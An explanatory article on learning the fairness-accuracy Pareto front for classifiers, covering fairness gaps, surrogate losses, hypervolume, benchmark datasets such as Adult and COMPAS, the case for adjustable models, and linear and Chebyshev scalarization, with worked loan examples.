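# One model for many fairness-accuracy trade-offs: learning the full Pareto front

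## What is the fairness-accuracy Pareto front?

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. A classifier trained only to avoid mistakes will often approve one demographic group far more readily than another. Developers can usually reduce that difference, but often only by accepting more mistakes. The fairness-accuracy Pareto front is the set of best available compromises. Each point on it pairs an error rate with a measure of unfairness, and no available classifier does better on one without doing worse on the other. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have tried to capture the whole front in one trained model, so that a bank or a regulator can choose a compromise after training.

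### Errors and gaps

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups, and could later learn who would have repaid. A positive decision is an approval, and a truly positive case is an applicant who would repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 36 |
| Approved, would default | 6 | 4 |
| Refused, would repay | 6 | 4 |
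| Refused, would default | 34 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Write $Y$ for the truth (1 if the applicant would repay), $\hat Y$ for the decision (1 for approval) and $G$ for the group. The error rate is the share of wrong decisions:

$$\text{error} = P(\hat Y \neq Y)$$

The classifier approves 10 people who would default and refuses 10 who would repay, which makes 20 errors in 200, or 0.10.

A group fairness gap is the difference between groups in some rate of the classifier, and zero is perfectly fair by that measure. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, give the two gaps that recur most often in this field. The demographic parity gap compares the shares of people who get a positive decision:

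$$\left| P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 2) \right|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among truly positive cases only:

$$\left| P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 1, Y = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 2, Y = 1) \right|$$

The bank approves 60 of 100 people in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2, so its demographic parity gap is 0.20. Among people who would repay, it approves 54 of 60 in group 1 and 36 of 40 in group 2. Both shares are 0.90, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. If the bank had refused eight people in group 2 who would repay, instead of four, that group's share would be 32 of 40, or 0.80, and the equal opportunity gap would be 0.10.

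One set of decisions can therefore be badly unfair by one measure and perfectly fair by the other. The table also shows why fairness can reduce accuracy. A bank with perfect foresight would approve only the 60 and the 40 who repay. It would make no errors but still have a demographic parity gap of 0.20. To close the gap, it would have to approve the same number in each group, and any number from 40 to 60 would produce 20 mistakes, an error rate of 0.10. Taufiq and colleagues make a similar point with two imaginary crime datasets, in which ignoring race reduces accuracy more where recorded crime rates differ between racial groups. Equal opportunity doesn't require any errors, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. But real classifiers are imperfect, and closing their equal opportunity gap usually reduces accuracy too.

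Complete fairness is easy to reach if accuracy does not matter. If the bank refused everybody, both gaps would be zero, but the error rate would be 0.50. Wei and Niethammer (2021) observe in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that a classifier deciding at random is perfectly fair by almost every measure, but that nobody would want it.

### Why training uses stand-ins

A developer trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, in small steps that lower some chosen quantity. The gradient, which lists the slope of that quantity with respect to each weight, gives the direction. Neither the error rate nor the gap has a useful gradient, because their slopes are zero almost everywhere. The network gives each applicant a score, and the bank approves those above a threshold. A tiny change in one weight shifts the scores a little, but unless an applicant crosses the threshold,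 no decision changes and both the error rate and the gap stay the same.

Developers therefore minimise surrogate losses, smooth quantities that stand in for the error rate and the gap. For the error rate the usual choice is cross-entropy, which grows the more confidently the network is wrong. For the gap, they take each applicant's distance $t$ above or below the threshold and replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth function $\phi(t)$:

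$$\text{surrogate gap} = \left| \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{group 1}} \phi(t_i) - \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i \in \text{group 2}} \phi(t_i) \right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups. If $\phi$ were a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, the expression would equal the demographic parity gap. For equal opportunity, the sums include only applicants whose true label is positive.

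A poor choice of $\phi$ can make the surrogate miss a large gap. Suppose each group has four applicants. In group 1, all four score 1 unit above the threshold, and the bank approves them all. In group 2, one applicant scores 7 units above and three score 1 unit below, so the bank approves one. The true gap is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The simplest surrogate, $\phi(t) = t$, averages to 1 in both groups, so the surrogate gap is zero and training has no gap to correct. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, flattens out at 0 and 1 and gives a gap of 0.28. A sigmoid ten times as steep gives 0.75, which matches the true gap to two decimal places.

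Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call this discrepancy the surrogate-fairness gap. They trace much of it to people far from the threshold, like the applicant at 7, whose scores count in full when $\phi$ has no upper limit. A bounded $\phi$ limits the error. If every smoothed decision lies within a small $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, each group's rate is off by at most $\gamma$, and the difference between two groups' rates is off by at most $2\gamma$.

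The effect is large in practice. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) trained classifiers under a required minimum ratio between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. The four-fifths rule in US employment law sets such a minimum at 0.8, which the bank above, at 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, would fail. With an ordinary sigmoid as the surrogate, the classifiers fell well short of the required ratio. With a curve closer to a true step, they nearly reached it. When the researchers made both curves 50 times steeper, the classifiers closely matched the required ratios.

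A steeper surrogate may be harder to optimise. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) built their surrogate from the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve, and warned that a steeper version approximates the step better but degrades the gradient. This is expected because a very steep curve is flat for nearly everyone, which brings back the original problem. Khatti and colleagues looked for this difficulty and did not find it, but their networks were small and their optimiser was more elaborate than the plain gradient descent common in deep learning, so the question remains open for larger models.

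Every trained classifier can thus be plotted in two ways, by the surrogate losses that training lowered or by the error and fairness gap that affect its users. Researchers differ in which pair they plot and score. A model can be among the best compromises on one plot and a poor choice on the other.

### Dominance and the front

Consider three models, each given as a pair of error rate and demographic parity gap:

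- A: (0.10, 0.20)
- B: (0.16, 0.14)
- C: (0.20, 0.02)

In the table, model A has the same scores as the bank's classifier. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A has the lowest error, C has the smallest gap, and B falls between them on both, so none of the three dominates another. B would dominate a fourth model at (0.18, 0.16) because B is better on both objectives, so someone who cares only about these two objectives would have no reason to use the fourth model.

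A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of objective values that such models reach. If A, B and C are the only available models, the front consists of three points. With many more models, it approaches a curve that runs from accurate but unfair to fair but inaccurate.

A model at (0.20, 0.05) has the same error as C and a larger gap, so C dominates it. But none of the three models is strictly better than it on both objectives. Wei and Niethammer call such a model weakly Pareto optimal, and some search methods guarantee only weak Pareto optimality.

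Taufiq and colleagues describe the same curve as the smallest gap that any permitted model achieves at each level of accuracy. A bank that tolerates an error rate of 0.15 can use only A, with a gap of 0.20. At 0.16 it can use B, and at 0.20 it can use C, which cuts the gap to 0.02. Moving from B to C narrows the gap a great deal and adds four points of error, while moving from A to B narrows it half as much and adds six. In practice, the whole curve is useful because it allows such comparisons.

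The front depends on which models count as available. If B did not exist, the model at (0.18, 0.16) would be on the front. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines the front over every mathematically possible classifier, whereas Taufiq and colleagues define it over a chosen class, such as neural networks, so the two fronts can differ.

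Most trained models are dominated. Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks on census data, using 15 trade-off settings on each of 100 random train-test splits. They measured unfairness as an estimated causal effect of gender on the prediction, which differs from both gaps above. After they discarded the dominated networks, 44 remained. They attributed the large number of dominated networks mainly to imperfect optimisation, and also found that many different settings produced nearly identical models.

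### Stationary models and stated preferences

Nobody can compare a network with every other network that might exist. Training methods rely on a local test instead. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the two surrogate losses. A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of their gradients is zero:

$$\alpha_1 \nabla \ell_1 + \alpha_2 \nabla \ell_2 = 0, \qquad \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

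Suppose a network has a single weight, and at its current value the first loss has slope 2 and the second has slope −1. Averaging these slopes in proportions 1/3 and 2/3 gives zero. Raising the weight slightly increases the first loss and reduces the second, while lowering it does the opposite, so no small step improves both.

A Pareto optimal model must pass this test, because otherwise a small step would produce a model that dominates it. But a model can pass without being Pareto optimal, as Padh and colleagues note. A neural network's losses have many local minima, so a model can be stationary near a poor minimum while another model, near a better minimum, is better on both losses. Proofs that a training method reaches a Pareto stationary model are common in this literature, but they don't show how far that model is from the front.

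A user also needs to specify which compromise to aim for. The standard way is to use a preference vector, a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. If the objectives are error and the gap, in that order, (0.9, 0.1) means that error matters much more.

People commonly interpret the numbers in a preference vector in two ways. In linear scalarization, they are fixed weights for adding the losses into one. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with HyperNetworks*, also use a second interpretation, in which the vector fixes the proportions between the losses. The user asks for a model whose losses are equal after each is multiplied by its preference number. If we treat the error and gap of the three models as losses, model A fits the request (2/3, 1/3), since 2/3 × 0.10 equals 1/3 × 0.20. Model C fits roughly (0.09, 0.91). On a plot of the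 two losses, all models that fit one request lie on a straight ray from the origin, so researchers often call a preference vector a ray.

### Scoring a whole set of models

Hypervolume is the usual score for a set of trade-offs, and larger is better. With two objectives, it is the area of objective space that the set dominates, up to a fixed reference point that is worse than every model in the set. With three objectives, it is a volume.

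With reference point (0.5, 0.5), A dominates a rectangle 0.40 wide and 0.30 high, with area 0.12. C dominates one 0.30 wide and 0.48 high, with area 0.144. The rectangles overlap in a square of side 0.30, with area 0.09, so the hypervolume of A and C together is 0.12 + 0.144 − 0.09 = 0.174. Adding B contributes only the 0.04 by 0.06 patch that neither A nor C dominates, which brings the total to 0.1764. This is an increase of little more than one per cent, even though a user who wants an error rate of at most 0.16 might value B highly.

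The reference point can change the ranking. With a reference point of (0.5, 0.5), C alone has a hypervolume of 0.144 and A alone has 0.12, so C ranks higher. If the reference point moves to (0.25, 0.5), because an error rate above 0.25 is considered useless, A ranks higher, with 0.045 to C's 0.024. Navon and colleagues use different reference points for different experiments, which is necessary when the losses have different scales, so a hypervolume is meaningful only within its own set-up.

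Adding a model to the set also raises the score or leaves it unchanged, so the score can favor a system that can produce any number of models over models trained one at a time. Navon and colleagues compared their hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, with ordinary networks trained separately for ten preference vectors. On the Adult census data, with one classification loss and two fairness losses, one version of the hypernetwork scored 0.658 when evaluated at 150 preference vectors, while the separate networks trained by linear scalarization scored 0.628. When evaluated at the same ten vectors as the separate networks, that version scored 0.624, slightly below them. A second version dropped from 0.648 to 0.631, which was still slightly above them.

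Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the compromise they asked for. A second score, uniformity, measures this. It is based on the products of each loss of the returned model and the matching preference number. Equal products score 1, and the score falls as their shares of the total become less equal. If a user requests (2/3, 1/3) and receives A, uniformity is 1. If the system returns C instead, the first product makes up about 95 per cent of the total, and uniformity drops to about 0.5. A high score doesn't mean the model is good, however. A model at (0.20, 0.40) lies on the same ray as A and also scores 1, although both its losses are twice as large.

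### The benchmark datasets

Researchers test these methods on a small stock of public datasets.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups usually compared |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year | Sex or race |
| COMPAS | Whether police arrest a defendant again within two years | Race |
| Default | Whether a credit card client defaults on a payment | Sex |
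| CelebA | A visible attribute of a celebrity in a photograph, such as smiling | Sex |
| FairFace | Apparent sex or age of a person in a photograph | Race |

The first three are tables of records about people, and the last two are collections of face photographs. For the photographs, the attribute and the groups vary between experiments. Adult is the most popular dataset. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of it in the literature it surveyed, against 30 for COMPAS and 18 for Default.

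A positive decision is a favourable prediction of high income in the Adult dataset, but an unwanted prediction of a new arrest in COMPAS. With that coding, the equal opportunity gap in COMPAS compares across groups how often the classifier correctly flags people whom the police arrest again. The best-known complaint about COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, concerns people who did not reoffend. Among them, the score marked black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants.

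Adult comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau and has 48,842 rows. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that the dataset's income cut-off of 50,000 dollars distorts results. That income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier can therefore be right about most people in those two groups by nearly always predicting a low income. A standard model reached 85 per cent accuracy overall and 92.7 per cent on women. The study also rebuilt the data with exact incomes and moved the cut-off. Near 25,000 dollars, close to the median income, closing either fairness gap reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near 50,000. Adult thus makes the loss of accuracy from improving fairness look smaller than it would with a cut-off nearer the median. *Retiring Adult* also introduced larger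 replacements drawn from recent census surveys, among them ACSIncome, with about 1.66 million records for 2018.

The news organisation ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data in 2016 from records in Broward County, Florida, to audit the COMPAS risk score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing error in the standard file of 7,214 people. ProPublica had dropped defendants with less than two years of follow-up, but only if they had not reoffended. The file therefore contains 998 too many repeat offenders and shows a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1 per cent instead of the corrected 36.2 per cent. The error has little effect on the risk score's measured accuracy or on its false positive and false negative rates.

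Even a corrected file would record arrests, which are an imperfect sign of crime. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so the mismatch between arrests and crimes varies with race. A classifier with no fairness gap on these labels could still treat people unequally relative to what they actually did. Also, nobody can observe whether a person in detention would have been arrested again if released. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods at all, since results presented without this context could mislead the wider debate on criminal justice.

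The same dataset name can also refer to different data. Navon and colleagues used 45,222 rows of Adult, Khatti and colleagues used 32,561, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports 47,621. For COMPAS, *Where to Intervene?* keeps 5,050 defendants, while Wei and Niethammer used 6,172. Scores on Adult from two papers may therefore differ in the people they cover as well as in their reference points.

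*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that most studies still test on one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit (which has only 1,000 loan records). A broader collection, FairGround, has been available since 2025.

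## Why would one model that covers every trade-off be useful?

A bank that knows which compromise between fairness and accuracy it wants needs only one classifier, trained for that compromise. In *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) call this the a priori approach. Each new preference requires another training run. In an a posteriori approach, the developer first produces a set of compromises, and someone picks one later. Researchers who want a single model to supply that set argue that users differ, that rules differ and change, and that people can choose sensibly only after they see how much fairness or accuracy each option gives up. They have better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

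### Different users and different stakes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, argue that the right trade-off depends on the stakes. In cancer prediction, they write, putting fairness before accuracy could lead to missed diagnoses. They rely on a survey by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, which asked people to choose the most ethical of three imaginary algorithms:

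| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and more for jail terms than for bail. But the survey defined fairness as equal accuracy for women and men, which differs from both the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. The most equal algorithm was also less accurate for both groups than the most accurate one. Accuracy for women fell from 89 to 86 per cent, so even someone who cared only about women would have preferred the most accurate algorithm. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how much accuracy people would give up to help a disadvantaged group.

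A larger survey found no statistically significant difference between applications. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in one of four areas. The share who favoured accuracy over fairness was 68 per cent for hiring, 75 per cent for mortgages, 78 per cent for medical insurance and 80 per cent for prison sentences. All four decisions are serious, so this result doesn't contradict the contrast between cancer and flu, but it does weaken the idea that a lender and an employer need different settings. However, the wording may have pushed people towards accuracy. The survey described bias as favouring brunettes, and the unbiased option came with "highly incorrect" results. People might have answered differently if asked about race and a small loss of accuracy.

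Two studies give better evidence that people disagree about the right trade-off for a single application. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), 179 people explored models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, then picked one from a Pareto curve. About 22 per cent chose the model with the least disparity between groups, and 17 per cent chose the one with the fewest errors. The rest chose something in between, more often on the fairer side. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), participants set their own limits on unfairness. Five argued for no gap at all, while ten wanted to allow some.

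Any fixed compromise would disappoint many of these people, and so would any setting of an adjustable model, because a court that uses one model for all defendants can apply only one setting at a time. This kind of disagreement is a reason to look at several options before choosing, but it only sometimes justifies changing the choice repeatedly.

### Rules that differ and change

Han and colleagues also argue that fairness rules vary between regions. They suggest that the labour market may expect more fairness in Germany than in North America, but the 2008 paper they cite is about employment contracts, so it is weak support for a claim about classifiers. Bosri and colleagues point to actual legislation: Colorado, Texas and Utah have their own AI laws, Illinois regulates AI in video interviews, and the European Union classifies hiring and lending systems as high-risk.

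An adjustable model helps when two regulators set different limits on the same gap. But if one limits the demographic parity gap and the other limits the equal opportunity gap, their rules call for points on different fronts, and a model trained on only the first gap has no setting designed for the second. A company that faces three known limits can also train a separate model for each instead of using an adjustable one.

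The argument is stronger when rules change after a model is trained, because developers can't train for a limit that regulators haven't announced. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* gives the example of a company that tunes a large language model to existing guidelines, which become stricter a few months later. Retraining the whole network to meet the new limit would cost too much. The example is hypothetical, but the reasoning holds for any model that is expensive to train.

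In *Post-Training Fairness Control*, Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026) make the same case for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees. Their system learns several fairness levels in one training run, so a company facing a new limit can move to the next level that meets it. Training penalizes the system whenever a stricter level would make the result less fair for an individual user, even if average fairness improved.

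### Seeing the costs before choosing

*Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) observes that people may not know their preferences until they see how a system performs under different settings. An earlier version, *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), criticised previous methods for returning a single solution that might not suit the people who had to use it.

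A model that covers every trade-off lets people see how many extra errors come with reducing disparity, which is hard to guess in advance. In their experiment, Yu and colleagues counted false positives and false negatives in each group and defined disparity as the larger of the two differences between groups. On one of their curves, reducing the disparity between black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or almost three extra errors for each unit of disparity removed.

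Showing people the curve also helped them understand it. Participants without the tool answered 37 per cent of the questions about trade-offs correctly, compared with 56 per cent for those given a graphical display and 66 per cent for those given a plain text version. Better understanding didn't make people more trusting overall. Of those who used the tool, 22 per cent came to trust the predictions more and 25 per cent less.

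None of this required a single adjustable model. Yu and colleagues generated a family of separate models and let people move between them, and Wei and Niethammer expected a practitioner to pick one network from their estimated front. The case for a single model therefore depends on how many resources a family of separate models requires.

### The cost of a grid of models

Suppose a developer wants one model for every preference vector whose entries are multiples of one tenth. With two objectives, the first entry can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the second is whatever remains. That makes 11 models. With more objectives, choosing a vector amounts to sharing out ten tenths among $m$ objectives. We can picture the tenths as ten dots in a row, with $m-1$ dividers marking where one objective's share ends and the next begins. The number of ways to place the dividers is

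$$\binom{10 + m - 1}{m - 1}$$

For three objectives this is $\binom{12}{2} = 66$, and for four it is $\binom{13}{3} = 286$. Halving the step size makes the growth much steeper:

| Objectives | Models, steps of one tenth | Models, steps of one twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 286 | 1,771 |

Four objectives is a realistic number. A bank has four if it tracks its error rate, the demographic parity gap by sex, the same gap by race, and the equal opportunity gap by race.

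Whether 286 training runs are a burden depends on the model. The small networks that researchers train on census tables take Han and colleagues about four seconds each, so the whole grid would take about 20 minutes, and saving training time is a poor reason to use a single model. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Multi-Objective Re-ranking with Policy Hypernetworks*, report that retraining an industrial recommender takes hours or even days. At one day per run, the grid would need 286 days of computing, although a company with enough machines could train many of the models at once.

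A grid can also miss the part of the front that matters, because evenly spaced preferences don't guarantee evenly spaced models. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), which presents an early method that trains one network for each of several preference vectors, notes that it is hard to know before a run whether the chosen vectors are the best ones. A developer may finish the grid, find no model near the compromise the bank wants, and have to train more models.

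Storage is a separate problem, because a company that wants to switch between trade-offs must keep every model available. Chen, Li and colleagues put the size of a modern recommender at up to 50 gigabytes. At that size, eleven copies would fill 550 gigabytes, and 286 would fill more than 14 terabytes. The method of Han and colleagues stores two sets of weights and mixes them, so it needs twice the memory of one model however many trade-offs it offers. Sharing most of the weights between the separate models would also reduce the storage a grid needs, but would make the models less independent.

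Even with a single model, the bank has to measure the error rate and the gap at every setting it plans to use, because good results at one setting don't guarantee good results at another.

### Who controls the setting

Papers in this field often say that "users" will choose the trade-off, but the word can cover people with very different interests. In the bank's case there are three roles:

- The developer trains the model and decides which objectives and preferences it covers.
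- The deployer, here the bank, sets the preference and applies the model.
- The applicant is judged by the result and usually sets nothing.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* lets "administrators" adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy to suit their operational needs. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) describes FairDream, a tool whose operator chooses the fairness measure, the size of gap that triggers a warning and the weight on accuracy. Bosri and colleagues surveyed the public because, they point out, the people affected by automated decisions are the largest group with a stake in them.

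Applicants could not simply choose the trade-off themselves. A group fairness gap is measured across many decisions, so no single applicant has a gap to adjust. Applicants would also have a reason to pick whichever setting approved them. They can still influence the choice collectively, through surveys, consultation or a regulator acting on their behalf.

The clearest danger is that a deployer will choose the least fair setting, because accuracy often earns a company money directly, while fairness mostly benefits other people. One participant in the study by Yu and colleagues lost trust in the algorithm after concluding that researchers could adjust it to produce almost any result they wanted. The measurement of fairness can be adjustable too. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes a dashboard that combines four fairness measures into one score, using weights that the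 user chooses. Without changing any decisions, a user could raise the score by giving more weight to the measures on which the system already does well.

A developer can reply by restricting the range of preferences the model covers. Chen, Li and colleagues train their recommender only on preference weights from a predefined range, which a company can base on its knowledge of the business. A lending model could likewise exclude preferences that give fairness little or no weight. But a minimum weight doesn't guarantee that the gap stays below a given size, since the same weight can produce different gaps on different data. It is safer to limit the gap itself, measured on the bank's own applicants, though this protects applicants very little if the bank alone chooses the limit.

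A bank without an adjustable model can also train an unfair one. Adjustability may even make an unfair choice harder to defend. If the bank uses model B from the earlier example, a regulator who can see the whole front can ask why it didn't choose model C, which removes most of the gap for four more points of error. The regulator can ask this only if the bank discloses the front.

Another objection is that people judged under different settings are treated differently. Two applicants with identical finances might get different answers because they applied at different branches, or because one applied after the bank changed the setting. The bank can also be unfair overall even if each branch is fair on its own. Suppose one branch approves 60 per cent of applicants from each group and another approves 40 per cent from each group, so that both have a demographic parity gap of zero. If 90 people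 from group 1 and 10 from group 2 apply at the first branch, and the numbers are reversed at the second, the bank approves 58 of 100 people in group 1 and 42 of 100 in group 2, an overall gap of 0.16.

Separate models in each branch would cause the same problem, so adjustability isn't the cause in itself, but it does make such differences easier to create, perhaps without anyone noticing. A bank can avoid most of them by using one setting for everyone under the same rules, recording each change and measuring the gap across all its decisions. But using one setting rules out much of the flexibility that Han and colleagues have in mind when they say that the stakes of one task can vary between individuals.

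### Choosing a preference vector

A model that accepts any preference is useful only if the user can specify one. *Panacea* (2024), a method for adjusting language models to several goals at once, acknowledges that it is unclear how to find the right preference vector for a given user. It suggests trying several, since changing the vector takes almost no computation. Chen, Li and colleagues treat choosing the best weights as outside the scope of their work.

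Trying several settings works best with two objectives, because people can see the trade-off as a curve. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023) calls it infeasible to show users a front with three or more objectives. But extra objectives also greatly increase the compute needed to train a grid of separate models, so the front is hard to show in the same cases where a single model would be most useful. Exploration can also mislead people if the model has learned the front badly. *Pareto Set Learning for Expensive Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) recommends letting users explore a learned front instead of asking them for numbers, but warns that exploring it is difficult until the approximation is good.

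Another approach is to ask for comparisons. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) assumes that people find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to put a number on each objective. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, tried this with 837 people. Each person saw ten imaginary job applicants and the predictions of two models, chose the better model, and repeated the exercise twenty times. The researchers then estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures of accuracy and fairness. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the weighted totals for the two models, they assumed that

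$$P(\text{person chooses model 1}) = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1} + e^{V_2}}$$

The probability is 0.5 when the two totals are equal and 0.73 when the first model's total is higher by 1. The estimated weights are those that make a person's twenty answers most probable.

The answers fell into five clusters with different priorities. Twenty choices give only a rough estimate of one person's seven weights, especially when the measures overlap. Yokota and Nakao also caution that opinions differ within a stakeholder group, and that treating the group as a unit can mean ignoring its minority.

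Even if the bank knew everyone's preferences, it would still have to choose one setting. Averaging the preferences is a doubtful solution when opinion is split, as it was in the study by Yu and colleagues, where almost two-fifths of participants favored one of the two ends of the curve. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, structured discussion between the parties or voting rules such as the Borda count, in which people rank the options and each rank earns points.

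### Use in practice

A limited search found no documented case of a bank, employer or court using an adjustable model of this kind to control a group fairness gap. The closest example is a recommender that Chen, Li and colleagues tested on live traffic in the shopping app Taobao. A hypernetwork sets some of the recommender's weights according to the current preferences, so staff can change the balance between objectives during a holiday promotion without retraining. The objectives were commercial, such as the variety of products shown and the flow of traffic to particular kinds of content.

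## How is one chosen trade-off found?

A developer who wants one compromise between error and fairness needs a training rule that steers a network towards it. Models that cover every trade-off mostly reuse these rules. Navon and colleagues, for example, trained one version of their hypernetwork with linear scalarization and another with Exact Pareto Optimal search (EPO). If a rule can't reach part of the front, a model trained with it to cover every trade-off may miss that part too.

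### Fixed weights

In linear scalarization, the developer gives the error a fixed weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and gives the fairness gap the rest. Training then looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the sum

$$w\,\ell_{\text{error}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{gap}}(\theta)$$

where the two losses are surrogates for the error rate and the gap. Much fairness training takes this form under another name. Wei and Niethammer point out that many popular methods minimise the error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty for unfairness, which is the same as setting $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

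If both weights are positive, a model that minimises the weighted sum of the two losses is Pareto optimal. A model that dominated it would be at least as good on both losses and better on one, so its weighted sum would be smaller than the minimum, which is impossible. The proof applies only if training finds the lowest sum any permitted network can reach. Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum instead, and then another network may dominate the result.

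The converse is false, because some Pareto optimal models don't minimise the sum for any weight. Take the three Pareto optimal models from earlier, given as error and gap: A (0.10, 0.20), B (0.16, 0.14) and C (0.20, 0.02). Their weighted sums are:

| Weight on error | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.148 | 0.092 | C |
| 0.6 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.128 | C |
| 0.7 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.146 | A |
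| 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.182 | A |

B has 0.06 more error than A and 0.06 less gap, so it beats A only if the weight on error is below 0.5. B has 0.04 less error than C and 0.12 more gap, so it beats C only if the weight is above 0.75. No weight meets both conditions, so B is never chosen. As the weight rises, the choice jumps from C to A at about 0.64.

On a plot, B lies above the straight line between A and C, where the front bulges away from the origin. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* demonstrates the problem with two artificial losses whose whole front bulges this way. At either end, one loss is 0 and the other is about 0.98, an average of 0.49. In the middle, both are 0.63, so with equal weights the ends have a lower average loss than the balanced solution. In 100 runs with different weights, linear scalarization found only solutions at the ends.

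### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization replaces the sum with a maximum. Training minimises whichever weighted loss is larger:

$$\max\{\,w(\ell_{\text{error}} - z_{\text{error}}),\ (1-w)(\ell_{\text{gap}} - z_{\text{gap}})\,\}$$

Each $z$ is the lowest value its loss could reach if that loss were minimized alone. If we set both $z$ values to zero and give error a weight of 0.467, A scores 0.107, B scores 0.075 and C scores 0.093, so B is chosen because its score is lowest. B is also chosen at any other error weight between about 0.41 and 0.56.

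The same approach works for any Pareto optimal model whose losses are both above their best values, using the weight that makes its two terms equal. Any model with a smaller maximum would then be better on both losses, which is impossible if the first model is Pareto optimal. But a model that minimizes the maximum may be only weakly Pareto optimal. If B didn't exist, C would tie at 0.093 with the dominated model (0.20, 0.05), because the maximum would depend only on their error rates, which are equal.

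The weights also depend on $z$. If we set $z$ to the best values among the three models, 0.10 for error and 0.02 for the gap, a weight of 0.467 would select C, and selecting B would require a weight between about 0.55 and 0.75. Wei and Niethammer therefore rescaled each loss, using the smallest and largest values they saw in training runs that optimised one loss alone. They also spaced their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, because evenly spaced weights often produce clusters of similar models.

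Their 44 undominated networks for census income came from this method. For comparison, they trained another 1,500 networks adversarially, and only 13 of those were undominated. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's score, and the classifier is penalised when the prediction is good. On COMPAS, the Chebyshev method produced 89 undominated networks and adversarial training produced 27. This is weak evidence that using the maximum works better than using the sum, because adversarial training also used a different measure of unfairness, and the number of undominated networks doesn't measure how good they are.

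### Mixing two models at random

For error and group fairness gaps, there is another way around the problem. Suppose the bank sends each application to model A with probability 0.4 and to model C with probability 0.6, regardless of who applied. Its expected error rate is

$$0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.16$$

Each group's approval rate is the same weighted average of its rates under A and C, so the difference between the groups is averaged too. If A and C favour the same group, the demographic parity gap is

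$$0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.092$$

If they favour different groups, the differences partly cancel and the gap falls to 0.068. Either way, the mixture has the same error as B and a smaller gap than B's 0.14, so it dominates B.

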